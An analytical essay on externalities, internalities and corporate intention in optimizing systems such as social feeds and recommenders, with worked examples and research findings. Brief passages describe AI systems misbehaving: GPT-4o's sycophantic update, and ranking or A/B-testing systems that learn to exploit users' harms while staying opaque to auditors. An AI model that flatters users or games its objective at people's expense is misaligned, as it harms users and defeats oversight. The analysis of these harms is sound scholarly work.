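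Kulynych and colleagues propose a measure of externalities in optimizing systems that is close to this idea of a correctable harm. They imagine a company that wants to do its best for society but may not fully know who benefits and who loses. The externality is the true social benefit of the system it builds minus that of the system it would have built with full knowledge.

Suppose a short-term rental platform must choose between two designs. The first is worth 100 to guests and hosts and costs the neighbours 60. The second is worth 80 to guests and hosts and costs the neighbours 10. A company that considers only guests and hosts picks the first, which has a true benefit of 40. If it had also considered the neighbours, it would have picked the second, which has a true benefit of 70. The externality is 40 − 70 = −30. Under the second design the externality would be zero, although the neighbours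 would still lose 10. A company can therefore impose a large externality even when it means well.

### Higher rents, bad bargains and regrets

Short-term rentals harm outsiders in two ways that economists treat differently. Noise from visitors may keep the family next door awake. This is a technological externality, which affects people directly. Rents may also rise, because landlords can now earn more from tourists than from tenants. This is a pecuniary externality, which affects people only through market prices. Kulynych and colleagues cite reports that Airbnb has changed both rents and the composition of neighbourhoods, and observe that such a platform can do this without discriminating against any of its users.

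Economists make this distinction because a price change moves money from one person to another. If 1,000 tenants each pay $50 more a month, they lose $50,000 and their landlords gain $50,000. By contrast, when the family next door loses sleep, nobody gains it. Economists therefore don't count pecuniary externalities as a source of inefficiency in well-functioning markets. These externalities can still be serious for the people who lose money, and they can be inefficient where markets are missing or incomplete. Korinek and Balwit put falling wages from automation in this category and worry that the lower wages add to inequality. They also point out that a company can impose large losses on a competitor by improving its AI, and that most societies accept this because customers benefit.

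Counterparty harm is a loss to someone who is party to the transaction, like the buyer who pays more than she would have under a fixed price list. She can at least refuse the deal, but a contract may not cover everything one side can do to the other. Pigou's example is the tenant farmer who, as his lease runs out, takes so much from the land that it yields less for years afterwards. Although the landlord is a party to the lease, Pigou counts this as a gap between private and social net product because the farmer doesn't bear the full cost. The remedies he discusses are changes to the lease, such as penalties for damage and compensation for improvements, an option the residents of the side street don't have.

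An internality is a cost that people impose on their later selves and ignore when choosing. For example, a man might watch videos until two in the morning and regret it at seven. As with an externality, the person deciding ignores part of the cost, but with an internality he can limit it himself, for instance by leaving his phone in another room.

### The user who pays nothing

It is hard to say whether a person who scrolls a free feed is a party to the transaction or an outsider. She could be called an outsider because the money passes between the platform and its advertisers, and because she has no say in how the platform ranks posts and probably doesn't know the formula. But supermarket customers don't negotiate either, and they are still parties to their purchases. The user gives the platform her attention and data in exchange for the feed, which looks like a transaction with a money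 price of zero.

A better argument for calling these effects externalities is that she didn't know about them. She agreed to see posts, and may not have agreed to anything the posts do to her. But an effect that one side didn't know about makes for a bad bargain, and she is still a party to it.

It is more useful to ask whether the user would have escaped the harm by never joining while everyone else carried on. If she loses sleep because she scrolls at night, she would have escaped it, so the loss is counterparty harm, an internality or both. If her country's politics turns nastier because millions of other people use the feed, staying off wouldn't have helped. That harm is an externality, because it comes from other people's dealings with the platform, to which she is not a party.

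In their chapter, Korinek and Balwit define externalities much more broadly, as any effect an AI system has on others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Their examples of those affected include people under surveillance, consumers whom a system manipulates into buying goods on false pretexts, and job or loan applicants who face unfair discrimination.

On the narrow usage, the deceived consumer is a counterparty because she bought the goods. Korinek and Balwit can reply that agreement obtained by deception isn't agreement. The rejected applicant's case is less clear, because her complaint is that no transaction took place. The narrow usage covers her if the employer bought its screening program from a software company, since she is an outsider to that sale, but there was no such sale if the employer wrote the program itself.

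The wide definition suits Korinek and Balwit's purpose of asking whether a system serves everyone it affects, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. A deceived buyer knows who sold her the goods and can ask for her money back, but a resident of the side street has no contract to cancel and may not know which app sent the cars.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between a user's own bargain and everyone else's through online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then repeated the question, telling users to assume that the researchers had asked all the other participating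 students at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, themselves included.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an amount of money, and a student selected for the study would receive that amount only if her answers showed she would accept it. Asking for more than she needed could therefore make her miss a good offer without raising the payment.

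| Average value of four weeks to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, others stay on | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, others asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All accounts, own included | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay for this, and on Instagram, 46% would. Including non-users lowered the averages further, to −$43 for TikTok and −$9 for Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

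The same student can need $55 to leave TikTok and be willing to pay $24 to abolish it, because the two questions compare her present situation with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be her utility from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) her utility from staying off. Set her utility in a world where nobody uses it at zero. Then:

value of her own account = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

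value of the platform's existence = u(1, X)

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be in a world without TikTok. Quitting while others stayed would leave her another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so she keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Ordinary measures of consumer benefit miss it because they assume that people who don't use a product lose nothing when others do.

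The table also shows a positive externality. A user's TikTok account is worth $16 less to her when the others have been asked to leave, because she has fewer people to interact with. Other people's use makes an account more valuable, but it also leaves people without one worse off.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation and map apps to test whether students wanted TikTok gone simply because they disliked technology companies or disliked seeing people on their phones. Users on average placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps. The researchers also asked users who wanted Instagram or TikTok gone why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

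The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation would also go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt about the plan may have made the trap look smaller than it is.

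The platform that users seemed to resent more also depended on how the researchers asked. When simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, but the responses were more negative for TikTok when money was involved.

A platform can profit from this kind of externality, because a company can raise demand by making it more unpleasant to be without its product, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that notifications may similarly steer users towards whatever they would most regret missing. If a ranking program learned to make staying off the platform more unpleasant because this increased engagement, the harm to people who stay off would be an exploited effect as well as an externality. A tax on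 use would be hard to set, because each user harms people who stay off the platform and benefits people who stay on.

### Forty-eight minutes a day

A student with perfect self-control could still fall into this trap. Regretting how much time one spends on a feed is a different problem, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated its size in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

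Researchers randomly offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while made people want them less later.

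Separately, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Most could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Although they got no reward for doing so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool. People who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to pay for it.

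The 22-minute figure understates the long-run effect, because using the apps more today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues built an economic model that combines the two results. It implies that, without self-control problems, participants would eventually use the apps 48 minutes less per day, a reduction of 31%.

That figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. The model assumes, for example, that demand is linear in price and that the time limits completely removed self-control problems. The second assumption is cautious, because the true effect would be larger if some problems remained. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried also gave larger estimates. On the other hand, the participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal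 use. The 31% also includes time in web browsers, not just feeds.

Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. People who use a platform more than they would like can still be glad to have it, and the paper cites estimates that a single platform provides American consumers with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

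A time limit can help with an internality, but it does little for a student who fears missing what her friends are doing, because she needs her friends to leave too. The two problems can also make each other worse. If one person's overuse makes it harder for her friends to stay away, they will use the platform more and form habits of their own. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this interaction.

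### Side effects as a stand-in for externalities

Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". They add that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. The proxy can still be useful, but it covers some side effects that harm no one and misses negative externalities that are not side effects.

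When a robot breaks its owner's vase, the breakage is a negative side effect but not an externality in the economist's sense, because the owner bears the whole loss. Avoiding side effects could still be a proxy for avoiding externalities if we treated the robot as the actor and its owner as one of the people it affects. Amodei and colleagues may have meant this, since they go on to say that they would like an agent to understand all other agents, including humans, and not to harm their interests. But "externality" would then cover harm to anyone, and would no longer distinguish damage to the owner's vase from damage to a neighbour's.

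Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, similarly describe externalities as effects on third parties that an optimizer's objective function doesn't reflect, and add that people inside an organization can suffer them too. In their example, a company assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue. The employees then stop running into each other, and collaboration suffers. The objective left out this effect, but much of the harm falls on the company that chose the objective, as it did on the owner of the vase.

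The opposite case is a factory whose owner has specified everything he cares about. His control program maximizes profit minus $2 for every kilogram of sulphur dioxide that reaches the nearby town, because that is how much he cares about the town's air. Filtering out a kilogram would cost $5, so the program releases it. Each kilogram does $30 of damage to the residents, who have no dealings with the factory and receive no compensation.

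The pollution is an externality, and a Pareto-relevant one, since the residents would gain far more from a filter than the owner would lose. It isn't a side effect in the strict sense, because the objective gives weight to the town's air and the program took the pollution into account. The objective isn't misspecified either, because the owner got exactly the tradeoff he wanted.

The proxy probably works better for commercial systems that have been running for some time. Firms tend to fix side effects that hurt the firm, so those that persist will mostly hurt other people. Even then, the proxy misses any harm to outsiders that the system benefits from. If a feed gains users by making it miserable to be the only student without an account, that misery is an externality but not a side effect, because it raises the feed's score.

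## Harms a firm intends, uses or accepts

A firm's feed may make people miserable when they stay off the platform. The firm may have planned this, learned of it later and carried on, or never found out. A harm is intended if the firm seeks it as an end or uses it as a means. A harm is accepted if the firm does not seek it but knows of or foresees it and allows it.

### From purpose to negligence

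The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the main degrees of intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king, or saw no danger to him, the death was unintentional. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, Bentham calls the death obliquely intentional, because Tyrrel thought it likely but did not shoot to cause it. If Tyrrel shot the king to rob his body, the death was directly intentional, as a means. If he shot the king out of hatred, it was directly intentional as an end.

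Companies seldom harm people out of hatred, so most disputes are about whether the firm used the harm as a means or only foresaw it. Under the definitions above, the robber who kills intends the harm, and the reckless hunter who kills accepts it.

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, has four degrees of fault. For a harmful result, they come to this:

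| Degree | The person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. That is a higher standard than the ordinary negligence in the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube.

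The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so a firm that merely knows of a harm does not cause it intentionally. The firm may still cause it wilfully, since knowledge is normally enough for that. If a law doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecutor only has to prove recklessness.

A firm with many users can reach the level of knowledge more easily than an individual can. Suppose autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, ruins the sleep of one user in 10,000. The risk to any one user is slight, but a firm with 10 million users can be practically certain that autoplay will harm roughly 1,000 of them, even though it doesn't know which ones.

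### Profiting from people who cannot stop

Many philosophers think it matters morally whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Under the doctrine described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The act must be acceptable in itself, the person must not intend the harm, and the good must be great enough to justify it.

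The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second, even if both kill the same number of people. They use "side effect" for any result a person foresees but does not intend, so whether the deaths are a side effect depends on the pilot's plan.

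Suppose a video app sells advertising and earns money from people who keep watching after they meant to stop, and who lose sleep as a result. The firm could say it doesn't intend the lost sleep, since it needs them to watch and would be just as happy if they woke up rested.

Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan (1994) observes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that hardly any plan strictly requires the victims to suffer harm. If people intend only what their plans strictly require, the doctrine will prohibit very little.

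One response is to treat a harm as intended if it is close enough to what the person aims at. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of explorers trapped in a cave behind a fat man. The explorers blow him up with dynamite and say they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot found the excuse ridiculous but admitted that it is hard to say how close is close enough.

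Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, instead looks at the part the victims play in the plan. In what he calls direct agency, someone deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves a purpose, and that involvement is at least part of what harms them. The harm itself doesn't have to be useful. In indirect agency, either the person has no such use for the victims, or the involvement the person intends for them doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn argues that direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victims as available for someone else's purposes.

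By this test, the video app harms its users through direct agency. It involves them in watching videos and earns money from that watching, which also makes them lose sleep. If the cooling fans at its data centre keep the neighbours awake, the firm harms them through indirect agency, because it does not use them for anything. Outsiders can be harmed through either kind of agency. If a platform hides comments from people without accounts so that they feel left out and join, it is using them too, although they have no dealings with it.

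Quinn limits the special objection to acts that would violate someone's right whatever the intention. Without that limit, his distinction can seem too broad. It would cover a bakery that profits from customers who eat its cakes, though some of them would be healthier if they didn't. It would also cover jury duty, McMahan's example, which deliberately involves people in something that restricts their liberty. A right that autoplay violates is hard to find for adults who understand the feature and leave it on, and easier to find for children or people the firm has misled.

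McMahan thinks this limit excuses too much. He imagines someone who sends a wealthy uncle out into a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping lightning will strike him. The request violates no right, but the hope makes the act far worse. By the same reasoning, a firm that adds autoplay to trap people who want to stop could be doing wrong, even if another firm could innocently add the same feature for convenience.

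Fischer and colleagues point out that Quinn's definition also doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm. In their example, Jack lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse to get him out of the library while Jack asks Mary for a date. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam, and Sam died as a result, but Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. If foresight isn't required, Mark would count as a direct agent of polarization even before he learned of it.

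### A formal test of intention

Direct agency describes how the app uses its viewers, but not whether the firm intends any of the harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a way to calculate whether it does. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. This resembles the test of intention for learning programs described earlier, but here we can apply it to the firm.

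Suppose the firm can choose among three versions of its app. Some viewers like autoplay, while others want to stop but don't. A prompt asking viewers whether they want to continue would let the second group stop without bothering the first.

| Version | From willing viewers | From viewers who fail to stop | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoplay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Autoplay with prompt | $10m | $0 | $2m | $8m |
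| Plain autoplay | $10m | $1m | $2m | $9m |

The firm chooses plain autoplay. To test whether it intends people to fail to stop, we imagine that the same people would fail to stop, and bring in the same $1 million, whichever version it chose. The version with the prompt would then earn $9 million, as much as plain autoplay. The firm would have no reason to prefer plain autoplay, so it intends the failure to stop.

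By contrast, the firm doesn't intend the lost sleep. If users were going to lose the same sleep anyway, the version with the prompt would still earn $8 million and plain autoplay $9 million, so the firm would make the same choice. If the firm knows about the lost sleep, it is an accepted harm.

In symbols, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if, for some alternative *a*′,

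E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O as it would be under a)]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this condition. The agent also intends to affect each member of the set.

The definition uses sets because people can have more than one sufficient reason for an act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and that either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Considering each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither. But if both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both.

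The definition also distinguishes intending to affect something from intending a particular result. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient's death, because an intended result must be the best one he considers possible.

Whether the firm intends some viewers' failure to stop can depend on which alternatives we compare. Suppose nobody has thought of the prompt, so the only alternative is no autoplay. If the same people were going to fail to stop anyway, no autoplay would earn $1 million, far less than the $9 million from autoplay. The firm would keep autoplay for its willing viewers, so it no longer counts as intending the others' failure to stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the comparison include the default option, the morally best option or others, and accept that people may disagree about the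 right model.

Whether an agent counts as intending a harm also depends on how the model defines outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. The agent intends only the collision if the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate outcomes, but intends the death as well if the model combines them. This is the problem of closeness again, and whoever builds the model has to settle it before doing the calculation.

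### What people call intentional

In everyday speech, people are more willing to say that a firm intentionally caused a harm it only foresaw. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this with 78 people in a Manhattan park. In half of the experiment, a company's vice-president proposes a program to the chairman that will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the program, which harms the environment.

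Other participants, chosen at random, read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions. Among those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said that he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers into the line of fire in the harmful version and out of it in the helpful one. Of those who read the harmful version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 70% of those who read the helpful version said he did not intentionally move them out of it. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

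These samples were small, but later studies found the same asymmetry. Michael and Szigeti adapted the experiment to groups in *The Group Knobe Effect* and reported evidence that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups. People may therefore speak of a firm's intentions without first asking which executive had them.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe suggests that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad, perhaps because they are more willing to blame than to praise. According to *Explaining the Knobe effect*, Adams and Steadman instead attribute the result to how people use language, with people saying that the chairman acted intentionally because denying it would seem to excuse him. *The Knobe Effect*, a review by Adam Feltz, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action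 and those that don't.

Both accounts make it harder to prove blame from intention. If people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it, the label can't be their reason for disapproving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. We may be inclined to say that this person intended the worker's death, but not to say the same of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, even though the worker's death contributes nothing to either rescue.

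Knobe's chairman also says outright that he doesn't care about the harm, which few executives do. Knobe's results are therefore good evidence of how the public will describe a firm that foresees a harm and openly doesn't care, but weaker evidence of how it will describe a firm that says it is sorry and is working on the problem.

### Willful indifference

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the chairman's attitude its own category in a decision tree for harms that AI causes to whole societies. Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, created the technology. If so, they ask whether its creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended to harm anyone. In the category they call "willful indifference", creators anticipate harms like pollution, mental illness or misinformation without intending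 them, and allow them as a side effect of a primary goal such as profit.

In their fictional example, X-corp tries to gain users through automated A/B testing, which tries different settings on users and keeps those that work best. The system learns to make users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the tests benefit users, but the strategy is profitable and there is never a convenient time to change it. One employee arranges an outside audit. The testing system is too opaque for the auditors to reach a conclusion, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

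Critch and Russell call such harms side effects because the firm's primary goal is something else. The problems between users are also an exploited effect in the reinforcement-learning sense, because the tests favour settings that gain users by causing these problems.

In the story, X-corp's managers have heard a complaint, but nobody has shown them that the product does harm. On a strict reading, X-corp might therefore belong in Critch and Russell's earlier category for technology that turns out worse than its creators expected. It is indifferent because its managers had a warning and little interest in following it up.

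The tree is less helpful when a company uses a harm as a means. If an AI system's creators intend harm, the only categories left are weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states. Critch and Russell have in mind cases such as terrorism and war, and a lawful company that deliberately creates problems for its users to sell them solutions would fit poorly in either category.

### "The firm knew and continued"

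Critics of a company often argue that it must have intended a harm because it knew about the harm and carried on. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The product harms people.
2. The firm knew that it did.
3. The firm could have prevented or reduced the harm, and carried on.
4. Anyone who knowingly carries on with something harmful intends the harm.

A firm's most obvious reply is that every product has foreseen harms. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars this year. If the fourth premise were true, every carmaker would intend those deaths, which is absurd. The premise also conflicts with Bentham's distinction, the Model Penal Code and the doctrine of double effect. The other three premises alone support only the conclusion that the firm accepted the harm.

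The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a harm doesn't become permissible just because nobody intended it. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he wants only to relieve the pain. The benefit has to justify the harm, and the person causing it has to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that choosing such an alternative can mean giving up some of the benefit. The firm behind the video app could protect its users' sleep by adding the prompt and giving up $1 million. If the sleep is worth more than that, the firm can't defend itself by saying that all products have drawbacks.

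Continuing to cause a harm can be evidence that a firm intends it, but doesn't prove it. An investigator would want to know whether the profit depends on the harm. A factory saves money by not filtering its smoke, but it would earn just as much if the smoke harmlessly disappeared. The app, however, would lose the $1 million if its viewers became able to stop when they wanted to.

The firm may instead dispute the second premise by saying that no single person knew. Suppose a researcher finds that autoplay keeps teenagers awake, someone in advertising reports that late-night viewing is profitable, and the chief executive reads neither report. The Model Penal Code counts corporations as "persons" where relevant, but it defines knowledge by what a person is aware of, and a company is aware of things only through its staff. A sensible rule is that the firm knows of a harm once the information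 reaches someone with the authority to change the product. Under that rule, the firm would know if an engineer had complained to the head of product, but not if the information was only in an unread file.

The firm may still be blameworthy even though it didn't read the file. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raises the probability of a harm compared with an alternative, and reduce the blame if the alternative is burdensome. They don't always use the agent's own estimate of this probability. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and the patient dies, they use the estimate the doctor would have made after reading them.

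Suppose the researcher's report shows that autoplay raises a teenager's chance of sleeping badly from 20% to 35%, but the head of product assumes it has no effect. The blame for choosing autoplay is zero if calculated from the head of product's beliefs, but 0.15, before any reduction for cost, if calculated from the report.

Actions, like knowledge, can be spread across many people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a group of fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each bears little blame if he justifiably expects the others to overfish, because his own restraint would then make little difference. As a group they could have saved the fishery, so their collective blame is close to 1. A dozen teams that each make an app slightly harder to put down are in a similar position, except that they share managers who can tell them all to stop.

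Finally, the firm may say that it read the research and was not convinced. This is a fair reply if the evidence is weak, and it bears on the first and second premises. But doubt often lowers the degree of fault without removing it. An executive who thinks a serious harm is 60% likely is not practically certain of it, so she lacks knowledge in the Code's sense. She is still aware of a substantial risk, and she may be reckless if she has no good reason to take it.

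Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. This makes doubt harder to use as an excuse. An executive who sincerely believes that the research is wrong is therefore in a better position than one who suspects it is right and waits for proof. The first executive may still be negligent if a reasonable person would have seen the risk.

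Whether a firm's doubt about harming users' sleep is honest depends partly on whether it tries to find out. A company that tests the colour of a button on a million users could probably test a bedtime prompt too. If it runs experiments on everything that affects revenue and none on sleep, it has partly chosen to remain uncertain.

### When an unforeseen harm becomes accepted

A harm that nobody foresaw becomes an accepted harm when someone with authority over the product learns that it is happening or likely, the firm has a workable way to reduce it, and the firm lets it continue after having had enough time to respond. A firm can accept a harm without being certain of it or indifferent to it. If Mark is dismayed by the harm but leaves his recommender running because the revenue is good, he has still accepted the polarization.

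How long a firm can leave a harm in place before it counts as accepting it depends on the product and the remedy. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, so the company could be said to have accepted the behaviour only briefly, if at all. A firm that needs six months to retrain a recommender has not accepted a harm merely because the harm remains after a week. But if it can switch off the worst feature that afternoon and waits for the full retraining instead, it accepts the harm in the meantime.

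An accepted harm can also become an intended one without any change to the product. Suppose being unable to stop watching is itself a harm, and the firm has known about it for a year. At first the firm compares autoplay only with no autoplay, and keeps the feature for its willing viewers. Then an engineer designs the prompt and shows that it would cost the firm $1 million, all of it from people who want to stop. If the firm rejects the prompt to keep that money, it is now using their inability to stop as a means.

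## One recommender measured against three objectives

An invented example can quantify the differences between a badly chosen objective, a cost to outsiders and a harm that the firm uses. Suppose a social network ranks posts by a formula that includes a weight, w, on provocative posts. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a day.

The coded objective is 20w − w², because provocation brings in advertising revenue with diminishing returns. The code omits the 4w the firm loses when some users tire of the arguments and leave. Subtracting that loss gives the firm's true payoff, 16w − w². Outsiders lose 6w because politics becomes nastier. If the users break even, society's payoff is the firm's true payoff minus the outsiders' loss, or 10w − w².

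Any payoff of the form cw − w² is highest at w = c/2, where it equals c²/4. The program therefore sets w at 10, although the firm would do best at 8 and society at 5.

| Setting | Coded objective | Firm's payoff | Outsiders' loss | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10 (best for the code) | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| w = 8 (best for the firm) | 96 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| w = 5 (best for society) | 75 | 55 | 30 | 25 |

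### Correcting the code

Outsiders lose 60 at the program's setting, which is 30 more than they would lose at the social optimum. Misspecification accounts for 12 of the extra 30, because outsiders would lose 48 at the setting the firm actually wants. The externality accounts for the other 18.

The firm has a good reason to correct the code, since lowering w from 10 to 8 raises its payoff by 4. Lowering w further to 5 would reduce the harm to outsiders by another 18 but lower the firm's payoff by 9, so the firm keeps w at 8. As on the side street, the best outcome for society still includes some harm, because lowering w from 5 to 4 would reduce the harm to outsiders by 6 but lower the firm's payoff by 7.

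Misspecification looks more important if we measure society's payoff instead of the harm. Correcting the code then gains 16, because the units of w it removes were bad for the firm as well as for outsiders, while moving from 8 to 5 gains only 9. These shares also depend on the order of the repairs. If the firm first added the outsiders' loss to the uncorrected code, the program would maximize 14w − w² and choose 7. That would raise society's payoff from 0 to 21, and the other correction would then add only 4.

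### A charge of 6

Now suppose the government charges the firm 6 for each unit of w. The firm's payoff becomes 10w − w², the same as society's, so it chooses w = 5 even if it doesn't care about outsiders. It pays 30, which equals what outsiders still lose, so if the government passed the money on to them, they would be no worse off than if w were zero.

The charge doesn't replace the correction to the code. If the firm enters the charge but still omits the users who leave, the program again chooses 7, and outsiders lose 42.

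What the government taxes also matters. A 50% tax on profit would halve the firm's payoff at every setting, so 8 would still be the firm's best choice. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a tax on capturing attention, partly because companies may never pay for moderation that goes against their financial interest. Such a tax would discourage provocation that holds people's attention, but it would also apply to harmless content that does the same, such as cookery videos.

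A regulator could charge a firm for a harm that the firm has already counted. Nokhiz and colleagues describe an objective with a penalty for harm to outsiders, to which a regulator can add a tax. If the firm voluntarily put a penalty of 6w in its corrected code and also had to pay the full charge, it would set w to 2. Society's payoff would be 16, no better than with w at 8 and no intervention.

### Revenue from people who cannot stop

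Suppose that 5w of the firm's revenue comes from compulsive use, by people who keep scrolling after they want to stop. If they became able to stop, the firm's payoff would be 11w − w². Its highest possible payoff would fall from 64 to 30.25, at w = 5.5, so compulsive use is a means to the firm's profit. The outsiders' loss is a by-product, because the firm's highest possible payoff would still be 64 if they were spared that loss instead.

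This test removes a harm and measures what the firm would lose. The formal test of intention, applied earlier to autoplay, instead guarantees the harm and checks whether the firm would change its setting. Suppose compulsive use brought in 40, its value at w = 8, whatever the setting. The firm would move to 5.5 and earn 70.25, so it must have chosen 8 partly for the compulsive use. If outsiders were going to lose 48 whatever the setting, the firm would stay at 8. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses such changes in behaviour to infer what a system intends without examining its beliefs.

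The two tests can disagree because a firm can profit from a harm without having made a particular choice in order to cause it. If compulsive use brought in 40 at every setting of w, the firm would lose 40 without it, but compulsive use would not affect which w the firm chose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* has a similar case, in which a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender collects its reward for watch time, but it does not intend this outcome because it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep.

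The charge of 6 covers only the harm to outsiders. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) describes a direct conflict between platforms, which do best when users consume too much, and consumers, who do best when something restricts their consumption. If compulsive users lose as much as the firm earns from them, society's payoff falls to 5w − w², and society's best setting is w = 2.5.

### What changes when the firm finds out

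Suppose the firm has corrected its code and set w at 8, and a researcher then shows it these figures. The payoffs don't change, but the firm is now responsible for harms it may not have known about before.

If it stays at 8, the outsiders' loss becomes an accepted harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how much difference the knowledge makes:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

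Here δ is the increase in the probability of the harm, and the larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose the harm is outsiders losing more than 30, which is certain at w = 8 and doesn't happen at w = 5. For a firm that knows this, δ is 1. Choosing w = 5 would cost it 9 in profit, so if N is 90, the blame is (90 − 9)/90, or 0.9. For a firm that reasonably believed w had no effect on outsiders, δ and the blame are both 0.

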